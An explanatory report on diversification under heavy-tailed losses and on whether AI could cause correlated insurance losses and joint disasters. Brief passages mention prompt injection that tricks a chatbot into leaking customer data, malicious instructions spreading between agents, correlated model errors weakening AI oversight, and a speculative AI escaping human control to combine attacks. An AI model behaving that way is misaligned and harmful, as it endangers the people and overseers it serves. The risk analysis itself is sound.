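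Two insurers that each face one of these losses might agree to split both equally, so that each pays the average of the two. The chance that the average exceeds x is

√(2x - 1)/x.

Agreeing to share losses makes each insurer more likely to suffer a large one. The chance that an insurer's loss exceeds x = 100 is 14.1% with the agreement, compared with 10% without it. For x = 10,000, the chance is 1.41% instead of 1%.

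Each insurer now bears half of each of two losses, so a single loss above 200 takes its total above 100. Because the tail is so heavy, the probability that a loss exceeds 200 is 7.1%, only slightly lower than the 10% probability that it exceeds 100. With two losses, the probability that at least one exceeds 200 is 13.6%. The remaining half a percentage point comes from pairs of losses that are both below 200 but add up to more than 200. If α were 2, a single loss would exceed 10 with a probability of 1%, but the average of two would do so with a probability of only about 0.6%.

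Chen, Embrechts and Wang proved in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) that spreading risk raises the probability of exceeding any given loss level when the losses are independent and follow the same Pareto distribution with an infinite mean. This holds for any number of losses and any way of dividing them. Sharing makes losses smaller but more frequent, and for these distributions the higher frequency always outweighs the smaller size.

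The proof is short for two equal shares. Start with α = 1, so that a loss exceeds x with probability 1/x and is never less than 1. If either loss is at least 2x - 1, the average is at least x, because the other loss is at least 1. The probability that at least one loss is that large is

(4x - 3)/(2x - 1)²,

which is greater than 1/x whenever x is above 1. A loss with α = 0.5 is the square of a loss with α = 1, and the average of two squares is never less than the square of the average. The penalty for sharing therefore carries over to α = 0.5, and the same argument works with other powers for any α below 1. At α = 1 the penalty is tiny. The average of two losses exceeds 100 with a probability of 1.03% instead of 1%.

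The penalty can greatly increase required capital. With α = 0.5, the 1-in-200 loss is 40,000 for an insurer that keeps one whole loss and about 80,000 for one that holds half of each of two losses. Chen and colleagues extended the theorem to rare catastrophes, as long as each causes a loss of this kind when it happens. They also note that the conclusion reverses for gains, so someone who invests in inventions with such heavy-tailed profits should hold many of them.

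If the mean loss is finite, sharing cannot raise the exceedance curve at every loss level. The area under the curve equals the expected loss, and sharing identically distributed losses leaves that area unchanged. If sharing raises the curve at some levels, it must lower it at others.

### Are real losses that extreme?

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collected estimates of α from earlier research:

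| Type of loss | Estimated α |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Some windstorm losses | About 0.7 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | About 0.85 |
| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses, such as fraud and errors | 0.7 to 1.2 |

These estimates are uncertain because they depend on a few very large losses. The data on operational losses covered more than 40,000 events in eight lines of business, yet α was significantly below 1 in only two. The range of α for earthquakes includes values above and below 1, so we can't tell from it whether insurers should share earthquake risk.

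A more basic objection is that real losses are bounded, because policies have limits and there is only so much property to destroy. Their means are therefore finite, so the theorem can't apply to them exactly. Chen and Wang reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that cutting them off at some maximum can give results that depend on the maximum chosen.

In *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, Ibragimov and Walden (2007) studied a related class of heavy-tailed risks with capped losses. They proved that a diversified portfolio is still more likely than a single risk to exceed any given loss level if the cap is high enough. The required cap depends on that level and on the number of risks.

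Their numbers seem to support the objection. For two risks with an α of 0.85, they found that a cap of almost 2,700 times the 1-in-100 loss would be enough. But they cautioned that their method uses rough bounds, so a much lower cap might be enough. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, later found a far lower cap for Pareto losses. With two equal shares, the penalty remains at every level up to half the cap. This is because a loss that reaches the cap already brings the average to at least half the cap, so capping it doesn't change whether the average exceeds any lower level. With n equal shares, the penalty is certain to remain up to the cap divided by n.

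The table returns to losses with α = 0.5 and shows the chance that the average of several exceeds 100.

| Losses shared equally | No cap | Each loss capped at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 22% | 22% |
| 100 | 79% | About 4% |

With a cap, small pools are just as harmful as without one, but a large pool helps. The expected loss is now 62, and the average of a hundred losses is usually close to that.

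Even a pool of two makes large enough losses less likely. With the cap at 1,000, a single loss has a 4.1% chance of exceeding 600, but the average of two has only a 0.4% chance. Whether an insurer should share therefore depends on how much it can afford to lose. If a loss of 100 would ruin it, it should refuse to split two such losses, but if it could survive a loss of 600, it should agree.

Ibragimov and Walden use the same point to reconcile their result with standard economics. As long as losses are capped, someone who is risk averse at every level of loss always prefers to diversify, because they care about the worst outcomes, which diversifying makes rarer. But a company's owners can't lose more than they have invested, so they may not care how far its losses exceed its capital.

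### Later extensions

Research in 2025 and 2026 showed that sharing backfires for a wider range of losses than was previously known. Vincent (2026), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, considers independent losses with different distributions. Because the losses differ, there is no obvious single loss to compare with the shared portfolio, so Vincent compares it with a lottery. In this lottery, instead of holding 30% of one loss and 70% of another, an insurer has a 30% chance of taking on the whole of the first loss and a 70% chance of taking on the whole of the second.

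Under Vincent's theorem, sharing is worse than the lottery at every level if cutting the insurer's stake in a loss always reduces the chance of exceeding a given level by a smaller proportion. The loss with α = 0.5 meets this condition. Halving the stake reduces the chance of losing more than 100 from 10% to 7.1%, whereas a proportional cut would reduce it to 5%.

An infinite mean is not enough for this. Vincent gives the example of a loss that exceeds x with probability 1/(x ln x) at high levels, which has an infinite mean but fails the condition for every possible stake. How a loss is divided can matter too. If a Pareto loss with α = 1 is rounded down to a whole number, holding half of each of two such losses is worse at every level than holding one whole loss, but holding 10% of one and 90% of the other is not. The uneven split has a 46% chance of exceeding 1.9, compared with 50% for a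 single loss.

Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, study losses that accumulate over time. They give conditions under which spreading a fixed exposure over independent risks makes an insurer more likely to be ruined by any given date. They also construct a case where sharing isn't harmful over a short period but is over all sufficiently long ones. Two losses can have nearly identical tails and still differ in whether sharing them is harmful at every level, so estimates of α alone can't determine whether it is.

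### The nondiversification trap

The capped losses in the table create a coordination problem. Suppose a hundred insurers each face one of these losses and have 100 available to pay it. An insurer that acts alone has a 10% chance of failing. If all hundred shared their losses, that chance would fall to about 4%. But if only two shared losses, their chance of failing would rise to 14%, and for a group of five it would rise to 22%. An insurer that expects the others not to share will therefore not share either.

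*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) models a "nondiversification trap," in which insurers refuse to cover catastrophes or to join a reinsurance market even though the market is large enough to share the risk fully. The trap can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, meaning their owners can lose only what they invested. An insurer with 100 in capital fails whether its loss is 150 or 1,000. If it splits a loss of 1,000 equally with another insurer that also has 100, both fail instead of one.

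Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency could organize the sharing. In the example, a government could ask all hundred insurers to sign up for a pool that starts only if everyone joins. The government wouldn't need to pay any claims itself.

Even then, insurers might need higher premiums to join. An insurer that acts alone pays on average only 19 of the 62 in expected claims, because it runs out of money in the worst cases. Its policyholders bear the other 43. In the full pool, the insurers would pay nearly all of the 62. Policyholders would be much better protected, but the insurers would lose money unless customers were willing to pay more.

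The case for a coordinator also depends on whether losses are capped. In the market Chen and colleagues analyzed in 2024, each participant starts with an uncapped loss with an infinite mean. Participants may swap whole losses but never divide them, and no agency could help by persuading them to share. They can still gain by passing losses to outsiders with a greater tolerance for risk. When losses have finite means, participants choose to share them.

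The trap is one possible explanation for the shortage of private catastrophe insurance. Correlated losses and the cost of capital can also make such insurance too expensive, and adding participants wouldn't necessarily solve either problem. Before setting up a pool, a government would need evidence that a large one would reduce the risk of failure.

### Safer firms in a more fragile system

In 1693, French forces attacked a fleet of about 400 merchant ships from England and the Netherlands. A large part of London's young marine insurance industry had covered the fleet, and 33 underwriters went bankrupt. Spreading the risk over so many underwriters had exposed much of the industry to a single attack.

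A similar problem can arise without heavy tails. Suppose there are two banks and two independent assets, and each asset has a 10% chance of losing 10 and otherwise loses nothing. Each bank fails if it loses more than its buffer of 4. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with a probability of 10%, and both fail with a probability of 1%. If they split both assets equally, a loss on either asset costs each bank 5, so both fail with a probability of 19%.

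With a buffer of 6, each bank can survive a loss of 5, so if the banks share the assets, they fail only when both assets lose money. Sharing reduces each bank's chance of failure from 10% to 1%, while the chance that both fail stays at 1%.

Equal sharing can never lower the chance that both banks fail. If each asset loses more than a bank's buffer, both banks fail whether or not they have shared. Sharing can only add cases in which one asset's loss is large enough to ruin both banks. The example with a buffer of 6 has no such cases, because each asset loses either 10 or nothing, and a loss of 10 split equally is only 5 for each bank.

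When losses vary in size, sharing usually makes each bank safer but joint failure more likely. Suppose the losses on each asset follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and each bank has a buffer of 3:

| Probability | Each bank holds one asset | The banks split both assets |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| At least one bank fails | 9.7% | 1.7% |
| Both banks fail | 0.25% | 1.7% |

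Sharing reduces each bank's chance of failure by almost two thirds, but makes a joint failure seven times as likely. Each bank's owners would want to share, but a regulator might not, since the failure of every bank at once could leave nobody to lend to businesses or buy the failed banks' assets. With these numbers, sharing is worse for society if a joint failure costs more than about 6.4 times as much as the failure of one bank.

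In a 2010 model by the economist Wolf Wagner, diversification makes banks more alike, and they diversify too much because each ignores the costs that a joint failure imposes on others. The following year, Nicholas Beale and colleagues showed that the expected cost of multiple failures depends largely on how much risk banks take and how much their holdings differ. They suggested that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways.

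That would avoid most of the conflict if there were enough independent assets. Suppose there are four assets like those in the table, and each bank holds half of each of two assets that the other bank doesn't own. Each bank still has a 1.7% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is only 0.03%. In practice, banks in the same economy may not find enough unrelated assets, and forced selling can link even those they do find.

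In "Diversification Disasters" (2011), Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden linked the dangers of spreading risk to heavy-tailed losses. They found that the gap between what is best for financial firms and what is best for society depends on the distribution of losses. Under some conditions, society does better if firms share less risk, because massive collapses become rarer.

In the 1980s, reinsurers at Lloyd's of London bought cover from one another in several layers, and many didn't realize they were exposed to the same loss more than once. After the Piper Alpha oil platform was destroyed in 1988, claims passed from layer to layer and hit firms that were already short of cash. Much of the risk that the contracts appeared to spread came back to the same group of firms.

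### When every insurer uses the same model

Firms can also fail together because they make the same mistake. Few insurers build their own catastrophe models, and only a handful of companies sell such models. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) cites a survey of insurers and reinsurers in Bermuda. The share that relied on a single outside model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, while the share that used three fell from 21% to zero.

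Heinrich and colleagues simulated an industry whose insurers cover catastrophes in four regions. The insurers sell policies, buy reinsurance, pay dividends and go bankrupt if they can't pay claims. Each insurer uses one of up to four equally accurate risk models. Each model underestimates the risk in a different region and overestimates it in the other three. If all insurers use the same model, they all hold too little capital for a disaster in the region it underestimates.

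The simulations covered 333 years each, and Heinrich and colleagues ran 400 for every number of models, with the same catastrophes each time. They then counted the waves of bankruptcies in which more than 10% of firms failed:

| Models in use | With reinsurance | Without reinsurance | With reinsurance and half the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
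| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

In the standard case with reinsurance, moving from one model to four reduced the number of large waves of bankruptcies by 63%. The total number of bankruptcy events, large and small, hardly changed. The average number of insurers rose from about 52 to 68. About 50% more of the property that people wanted to insure went without cover with one model than with four.

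Reinsurance slightly reduced the number of large waves when all firms used the same model. But with four models, it increased the number by 27%, probably because a failed reinsurer could bring down the insurers that relied on it.

Doubling the capital that firms aimed to hold prevented more large waves than adding three models did, although it also tied up more money. In the standard case, firms aimed to hold twice the 1-in-200 loss that their models estimated. With a single model, large waves were more than five times as frequent when firms aimed to hold only that loss.

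The simulation probably overstates what a regulator could gain by encouraging more models. It assumes that a new model is as accurate as the old one and has its largest error somewhere else. Real modelers study the same short records of storms and earthquakes, so they may all underestimate the same danger. A new model could also be less accurate.

Combining models creates the same conflict as sharing assets. An insurer that averages the results of several models will usually make smaller errors than one that uses a single model. But if every insurer averages the same models, they will all make the same remaining errors. Heinrich and colleagues recognize both effects, but they gave each simulated insurer only one model, so they didn't test how to balance them.

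### When ordinary diversification still wins

Diversification remains the right choice for someone who bears all of their own losses, whenever those losses have finite means. Vincent restates the standard proof with the same lottery as before. Once the size of every loss is known, the lottery's average result equals what the shared portfolio would pay. The lottery therefore has the same expected loss as sharing but adds a gamble over which loss the insurer gets, which anyone who is risk averse at all levels of loss would rather avoid.

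This argument doesn't require independence. Correlation can reduce the benefit of diversification to zero, as the pooling formula showed, but it can't make a risk-averse person prefer the lottery.

Most investors in shares face losses with heavy tails but finite means. Ibragimov and Walden list studies of stocks and stock indexes in which the estimates of α mostly lie between 1.5 and 5. Sharing risk is also unlikely to hurt car and household insurers, because their policies have limits and they can pool thousands of them.

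To benefit from spreading risk, a firm that can survive only a limited loss needs a large enough pool as well as losses with a finite mean. In the example of banks with a buffer of 4, splitting two assets raised each bank's chance of failure from 10% to 19%. With a third bank and a third independent asset, a loss on one asset would cost each bank only 3.3. All three would survive unless at least two assets lost money, so each bank's chance of failure would fall to 2.8%. But the chance of all three failing together would be 2.8%, compared with 0.1% if each had kept its own asset.

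## Could AI cause many losses, and several kinds of harm, at once?

Thousands of businesses now rely on the same few AI systems, much as insurers rely on the same few catastrophe models. A fault in one of those systems, or an attack method that works against several of them, could cause losses at many companies in the same week. Some researchers also worry that different kinds of disaster, such as a cyberattack on a power grid and the release of an engineered virus, could happen at the same time.

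AI could cause many losses at once without causing several kinds of harm. A faulty AI system could, for example, halt work at a thousand companies without making an epidemic any more likely. Insurers have studied how one cause could produce many losses, but there is very little evidence on whether different kinds of harm would coincide.

### Exclusions for AI

Most commercial AI products run on foundation models, large general-purpose models like those behind chatbots, which their developers rent to other businesses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments.

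In late 2025 three American insurers, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators to let them exclude claims related to AI. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which summarizes reporting by the Financial Times, says that Berkley's wording would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI is only a minor part of a product. AIG told regulators it had no plans to use its exclusions yet but wanted the option. Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded those that could cause widespread, simultaneous losses. Chubb would therefore still cover losses that pooling can handle, whereas Berkley's wording would exclude them.

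Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon explained such caution by saying that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose AI had malfunctioned, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused a thousand losses at once. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* gives his figure as 1,000 or 10,000 claims.

The total loss depends on the size of each claim as well as the number of claims. A thousand claims of $500,000 each come to $500 million, but at $44 million each they would match the $44 billion that Howden counted for COVID-19. Insurers don't know how many policies one fault would affect or how large each claim would be.

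When the companies an insurer covers share a few AI providers, its worst years can be much worse, even if the expected number of claims stays the same. Suppose an insurer covers 900 companies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, it can expect nine a year, and 20 or more only about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose the companies are split equally among three AI providers, and half of each company's risk comes from a 0.5% chance that its provider fails and causes a claim at every company that uses it. The expected number of claims is still about nine, but about once in 67 years at least 300 companies will claim together. If the companies were spread equally over 30 providers with the same failure rate, some provider would fail about once in seven years, but each failure would cause only 30 claims.

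### Policies that don't mention AI

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that a growing number of insurers are filing to use them. But most insurers have taken no position, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026), which summarizes a RAND report by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson.

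Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither grants nor excludes it. Trout and colleagues say that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) is silent. The figure must be rough, since they also quote the view that many insurers have no data on their exposure.

Silent cover makes accumulation hard to calculate, as the disease clauses in British business policies did before the pandemic. An insurer can add up its policies, but it can't know whether a court will rule that a given policy covers a loss from AI. Romanosky and Robinson also list "legal shock" among the ways AI losses could accumulate. One ruling could make many companies liable for something they had all been doing for years.

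A single AI incident can also lead to claims on more than one type of insurance. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide for corporate customers from April 2026, calls AI a "multiplier of existing insured perils". For example, if an attacker tricks a company's chatbot into revealing customers' data, the company might claim on both its cyber policy and its professional liability policy. If the same insurer sold both policies, it would face both claims.

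Exclusions protect insurers from accumulated losses but leave those losses with policyholders, as the pandemic exclusions of 2020 did. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

### Two industry reports

In March 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published a paper on AI risk, written with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, a company that provides AI insurance. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports that the paper's main argument about accumulation is that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries together, whereas a storm damages a limited area over a limited time.

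The report by Trout and colleagues came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Its many co-authors include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities. They describe a disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct damage. If insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out, the disaster could reduce US output by several trillion dollars over five years.

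Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this is a scenario rather than a forecast, and that AIUC benefits if demand for AI insurance grows. PYMNTS reports in *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

AIUC's commercial interest is a good reason to doubt its largest figures, but the report also gives reasons not to be alarmed. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could work on many AI systems, including malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another, but Trout and colleagues know of none that has persisted or caused a major loss. Developers often fix flaws quickly, and they keep rebuilding large parts of the technology, so a hidden flaw has less time to spread. Providers run several families of models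 that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on these models keep a backup from another provider.

Trout and colleagues are less confident about what will happen when millions of agents from different companies interact. One agent's response can change what others do, much as one fund's forced sales made other funds sell in 2008. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study failures from such interactions full-time.

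In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found no publicly advertised product that covers the combined losses of many insurers from one provider's failure. Catastrophe bonds could in principle do so, but there is no agreed trigger for payment, since the length of an outage may be a poor guide to the size of the claims. They also suggest that a provider failure with widespread losses would test their concern. If it did not seriously disrupt the insurance market, the problem would probably be smaller than insurers think.

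### The CrowdStrike outage

An ordinary software failure has already provided something close to that test. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but customers had to repair many of the computers by hand.

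Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated insured losses worldwide at $300 million to $1 billion, and the modeling firm CyberCube estimated them at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Even the highest estimate of insured losses was about a tenth of the world's annual cyber insurance premiums.

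Insurers paid so little partly because many policies cover lost income only after an outage has lasted 8 to 12 hours. Large companies also had high deductibles, and many policies capped payouts at a lower amount for failures at a supplier. As in the pandemic, contract wording limited how much of the damage insurers covered. By Leung and colleagues' test, the outage is evidence that insurers can survive a widespread failure at one supplier, at least while their policies contain such limits.

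The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the CrowdStrike outage was accidental, had a known remedy and destroyed little data. NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread through Ukrainian accounting software, permanently scrambled the data on many companies' computers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. Insurers paid roughly $3 billion of it, mostly under policies that weren't written with cyberattacks in mind. NotPetya cost them at least twice as much as CyberCube's highest estimate for CrowdStrike, though it reached far fewer computers.

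### When different models make the same mistakes

A backup model from another provider helps if the main model goes offline, but it helps less if both models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), compared more than 350 language models. In one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

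Models from the same provider or with a similar design tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) used a measure that corrects for accuracy and also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. Gallagher Re has suggested that this may be partly because developers compete for high scores on the same tests, as reported in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

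Suppose a company uses one model that makes an error in 5% of cases and a second model, with the same error rate, to check the first. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the second model also fails on half of the cases the first gets wrong, both are wrong in 2.5%, ten times as often. The second model then catches half of the first model's errors, but a company that assumed independence would expect it to catch 95%.

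These studies probably overstate how often models share mistakes, because the official answer keys contain some errors. When a key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer can appear to share a mistake. The tests also provide little evidence of whether two agents would make the same costly error at work or fall for the same attack.

Backups may share other weaknesses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60% of cloud computing, according to Trout and colleagues, so models from two providers may run in the same company's data centers. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed counting how many institutions depend on the same model, data source or platform. Insurers could use this count to calculate their accumulation without estimating a correlation.

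### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers can also cause many losses by using AI against organizations that don't use it. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

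Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). The daily rate therefore rose at least about eightfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figure is a count of reports, not losses, and it doesn't show how many attacks would have happened without AI.

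In this wave, many attackers adopted similar tools over several months, whereas the CrowdStrike outage came from one fault that crashed millions of computers within hours. Cheaper AI raises the chance of a claim for every policyholder. Insurers can charge more for new policies, but usually not for those they have already sold. They may also disagree with reinsurers over whether hundreds of attacks with the same tool count as one event or many, as they did over cancelled conferences.

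### Little evidence on different kinds of harm

The CrowdStrike outage and the attacks of 2026 show that one cause can reach many organizations. They don't show that different kinds of AI disaster would happen together. The kinds people worry about most have different causes and need different things besides a capable model:

| Harm | Who might cause it | What it needs besides AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminals and governments | Poorly defended computers |
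| Biological misuse | Governments, terrorist groups, lone scientists | A laboratory, materials and practical skill |
| Mass deception | Governments, political groups, fraudsters | A large audience that believes it |
| System failure | Possibly nobody on purpose | Many organizations relying on one system |

Incident records can't show how often these harms coincide. Romanosky and Robinson examined a database of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, of which 599 concerned misinformation or deepfakes (fake images, audio or video of real people). Most were small compared with the disasters in the table. No AI-enabled biological catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can calculate from past incidents how often one would accompany a major cyberattack.

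Deception and cybercrime do overlap at a smaller scale, because criminals use one to commit the other. In 2024, fraudsters used deepfake video calls to impersonate senior executives of the engineering firm Arup and persuaded an employee to transfer about $25 million. Such cases make it plausible that a large cyberattack would come with deception, but they are not evidence about whether it would come with a biological attack.

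### Arguments for joint disasters

One argument that AI could cause several kinds of harm at once is that its abilities tend to improve together. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in language models' scores across a range of tests, so a model that is better at programming is usually better at science too. Trout and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system, and that experts fear future models will gain dangerous abilities in biology.

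The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in 2025 for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. If the same advance also made a major cyberattack more likely, AI capability would be a common driver of both.

But a common driver may cause less clustering than it seems. Suppose that some dangerous capability is present in half of all years, and that it raises the yearly chance of a cyber disaster and of a biological attack from 1% to 5% each. Each then has an average chance of 3%. If they are otherwise independent, both occur in 0.13% of years, compared with 0.09% if they were fully independent. By contrast, if one in five cyber disasters led directly to a biological attack in the same year, both would occur in at least 0.6%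 of years.

The common driver matters here only because we don't know which kind of year is coming. Once the capability is permanently available, each disaster has a 5% chance of occurring each year, and the two can be independent again. Both would then occur in 0.25% of years, 25 times as often as before the capability existed. Most of the added danger would come from each disaster being more likely on its own.

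A direct link could arise if an attacker took advantage of a government busy with another crisis. One week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone began mailing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI later blamed an American military scientist with no connection to the hijackers. Governments can also plan attacks to coincide. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used.

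Disasters can make each other worse even if they coincide by chance. In March 2020, a cyberattack forced a hospital in the Czech city of Brno to postpone surgeries while it was testing patients for COVID-19.

The most speculative argument is that an advanced AI system might escape human control and combine cyberattacks, deception and biological attacks to cause harm. Different people usually cause these harms, but that would offer no protection if one system could cause them all. Trout and colleagues include loss of control among the risks too large for private insurance, but there is no record of past losses from which to estimate its probability.

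### Arguments against joint disasters

The different requirements in the table are a reason to expect disasters to happen separately. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and wanted to kill many people by several means. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway two years later killed 13 people. The cult might have learned from an AI system that its anthrax strain was harmless, but the system couldn't have supplied a better one. A criminal gang that wants ransom payments has little reason to attempt such an attack.

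Attackers also do not always become more active in a crisis. In April 2020, the British and American cybersecurity agencies reported more scams and attacks that used COVID-19 as bait, but said that overall cybercrime had not increased. Criminals seem to have changed their methods rather than launched more attacks. The report covered only the first weeks of the pandemic, so it is weak evidence about what better-equipped attackers would do in a longer emergency.

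A first disaster might also prevent a second by prompting governments to restrict AI. Trout and colleagues think a serious AI accident could set back adoption by a decade, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power. Such a reaction would make disasters less likely to occur together than if they were independent.

How much this helps depends on the speed of the response. Suppose that two disasters would otherwise strike at random times in the same year. Fully effective restrictions introduced six months after the first would prevent the second in only 25% of cases, while restrictions introduced after one month would prevent it in 84%. Governments have varied widely in how fast they respond. About an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center, US regulators ordered every civilian aircraft to land, but Japan took 14 months to shut down the last of its nuclear reactors after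 the Fukushima accident of 2011.

Restrictions also work better on some models than on others. A company can cut off access within minutes to a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded. Attackers were using such models in the autumn of 2026.

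## How should spending on defenses against AI threats allow for joint events?

A government or charity that funds defenses against AI threats has to divide its money now, even though nobody knows how often a major cyberattack and a biological attack would coincide. It can pay for defenses against particular threats, or for measures that would help in many kinds of crisis, such as emergency staff and backup communications. A defense portfolio is a set of such defenses and measures paid for from one limited budget. The best mix depends partly on how likely the threats are to occur together.

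### An illustrative budget

In this invented example, threats A and B each have a 10% chance of occurring in a given year. Either event alone causes a loss of 1, but both together cause a loss of 10, because hospitals and emergency services can't cope with two crises at once. A planner can buy one of two equally priced defenses. A tailored defense halves the probability of A, whether or not B occurs. A general defense prevents neither event, but it adds enough response capacity to cut the loss from a joint event from 10 to 4.

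Let a and b be the probabilities of the two threats, j the probability that both occur, and K the cost if they do. Adding a and b counts the joint years twice, so exactly one threat occurs with probability a + b - 2j. The expected loss is therefore

a + b + (K - 2)j.

If the threats are independent, j is 1% and the expected loss without any defense is 0.28. The tailored defense lowers a to 5% and j to 0.5%, which reduces the loss to 0.19. The general defense lowers K to 4, which reduces the loss only to 0.22, so the planner should buy the tailored defense.

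Now suppose that the threats share a common driver, such as a widely available AI model with dangerous abilities. The driver is present in 10% of years. Each threat has a 55% chance of occurring in those years and a 5% chance in other years, and the two are otherwise independent. Each threat's overall probability is still 10%, but j rises to 3.25%.

| Expected loss | Independent threats | Common driver | Common driver that also defeats the tailored defense |
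|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Tailored defense | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| General defense | 0.22 | 0.265 | 0.265 |

With the driver, the general defense becomes slightly better. In the last column, the tailored defense works only in ordinary years. For instance, a filter that blocks known attack methods might fail against a model that invents new ones. The tailored defense then barely reduces the loss, because most joint events happen in the years when it doesn't work.

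The general defense could also fail in years when the driver is present. The expected loss would then be 0.45, slightly higher than with a tailored defense that has the same weakness. In this example, whether a defense works when the driver is present matters much more than which of the two is chosen.

### Which side of the threshold?

The planner doesn't need a precise estimate of j, the joint probability before any defense. The expected loss is 0.15 + 4j with the tailored defense and 0.20 + 2j with the general one. These are equal when j is 2.5%, so the tailored defense is better if j is lower and the general one is better if j is higher.

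A planner who can't tell whether j is above or below 2.5% should compare 2.5% with the average of the plausible values of j, weighted by how likely each one is. If the planner thinks there is a 60% chance that j is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 6%, the average is 3%, so the general defense has the lower expected loss even though the lower value of j is more likely.

The threshold may be easier to think about as a conditional probability. Since A occurs in 10% of years, a j of 2.5% means that B occurs in a quarter of the years when A does. The planner can ask experts whether a year with a major cyberattack would have more than a 25% chance of a biological attack as well. The threshold stays at 25% if both threats are rarer, as long as they are equally likely and the costs are the same.

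That standard is hard for rare threats to meet. In the previous section's example of a dangerous capability that is present in half of all years, a year with one disaster had only about a 4% chance of the other. Even if one in five cyber disasters led directly to a biological attack, that chance would be at least 20%, but not clearly above 25%. Because there is little evidence that AI threats would coincide, a planner who accepted this example's costs would usually choose the tailored defense.

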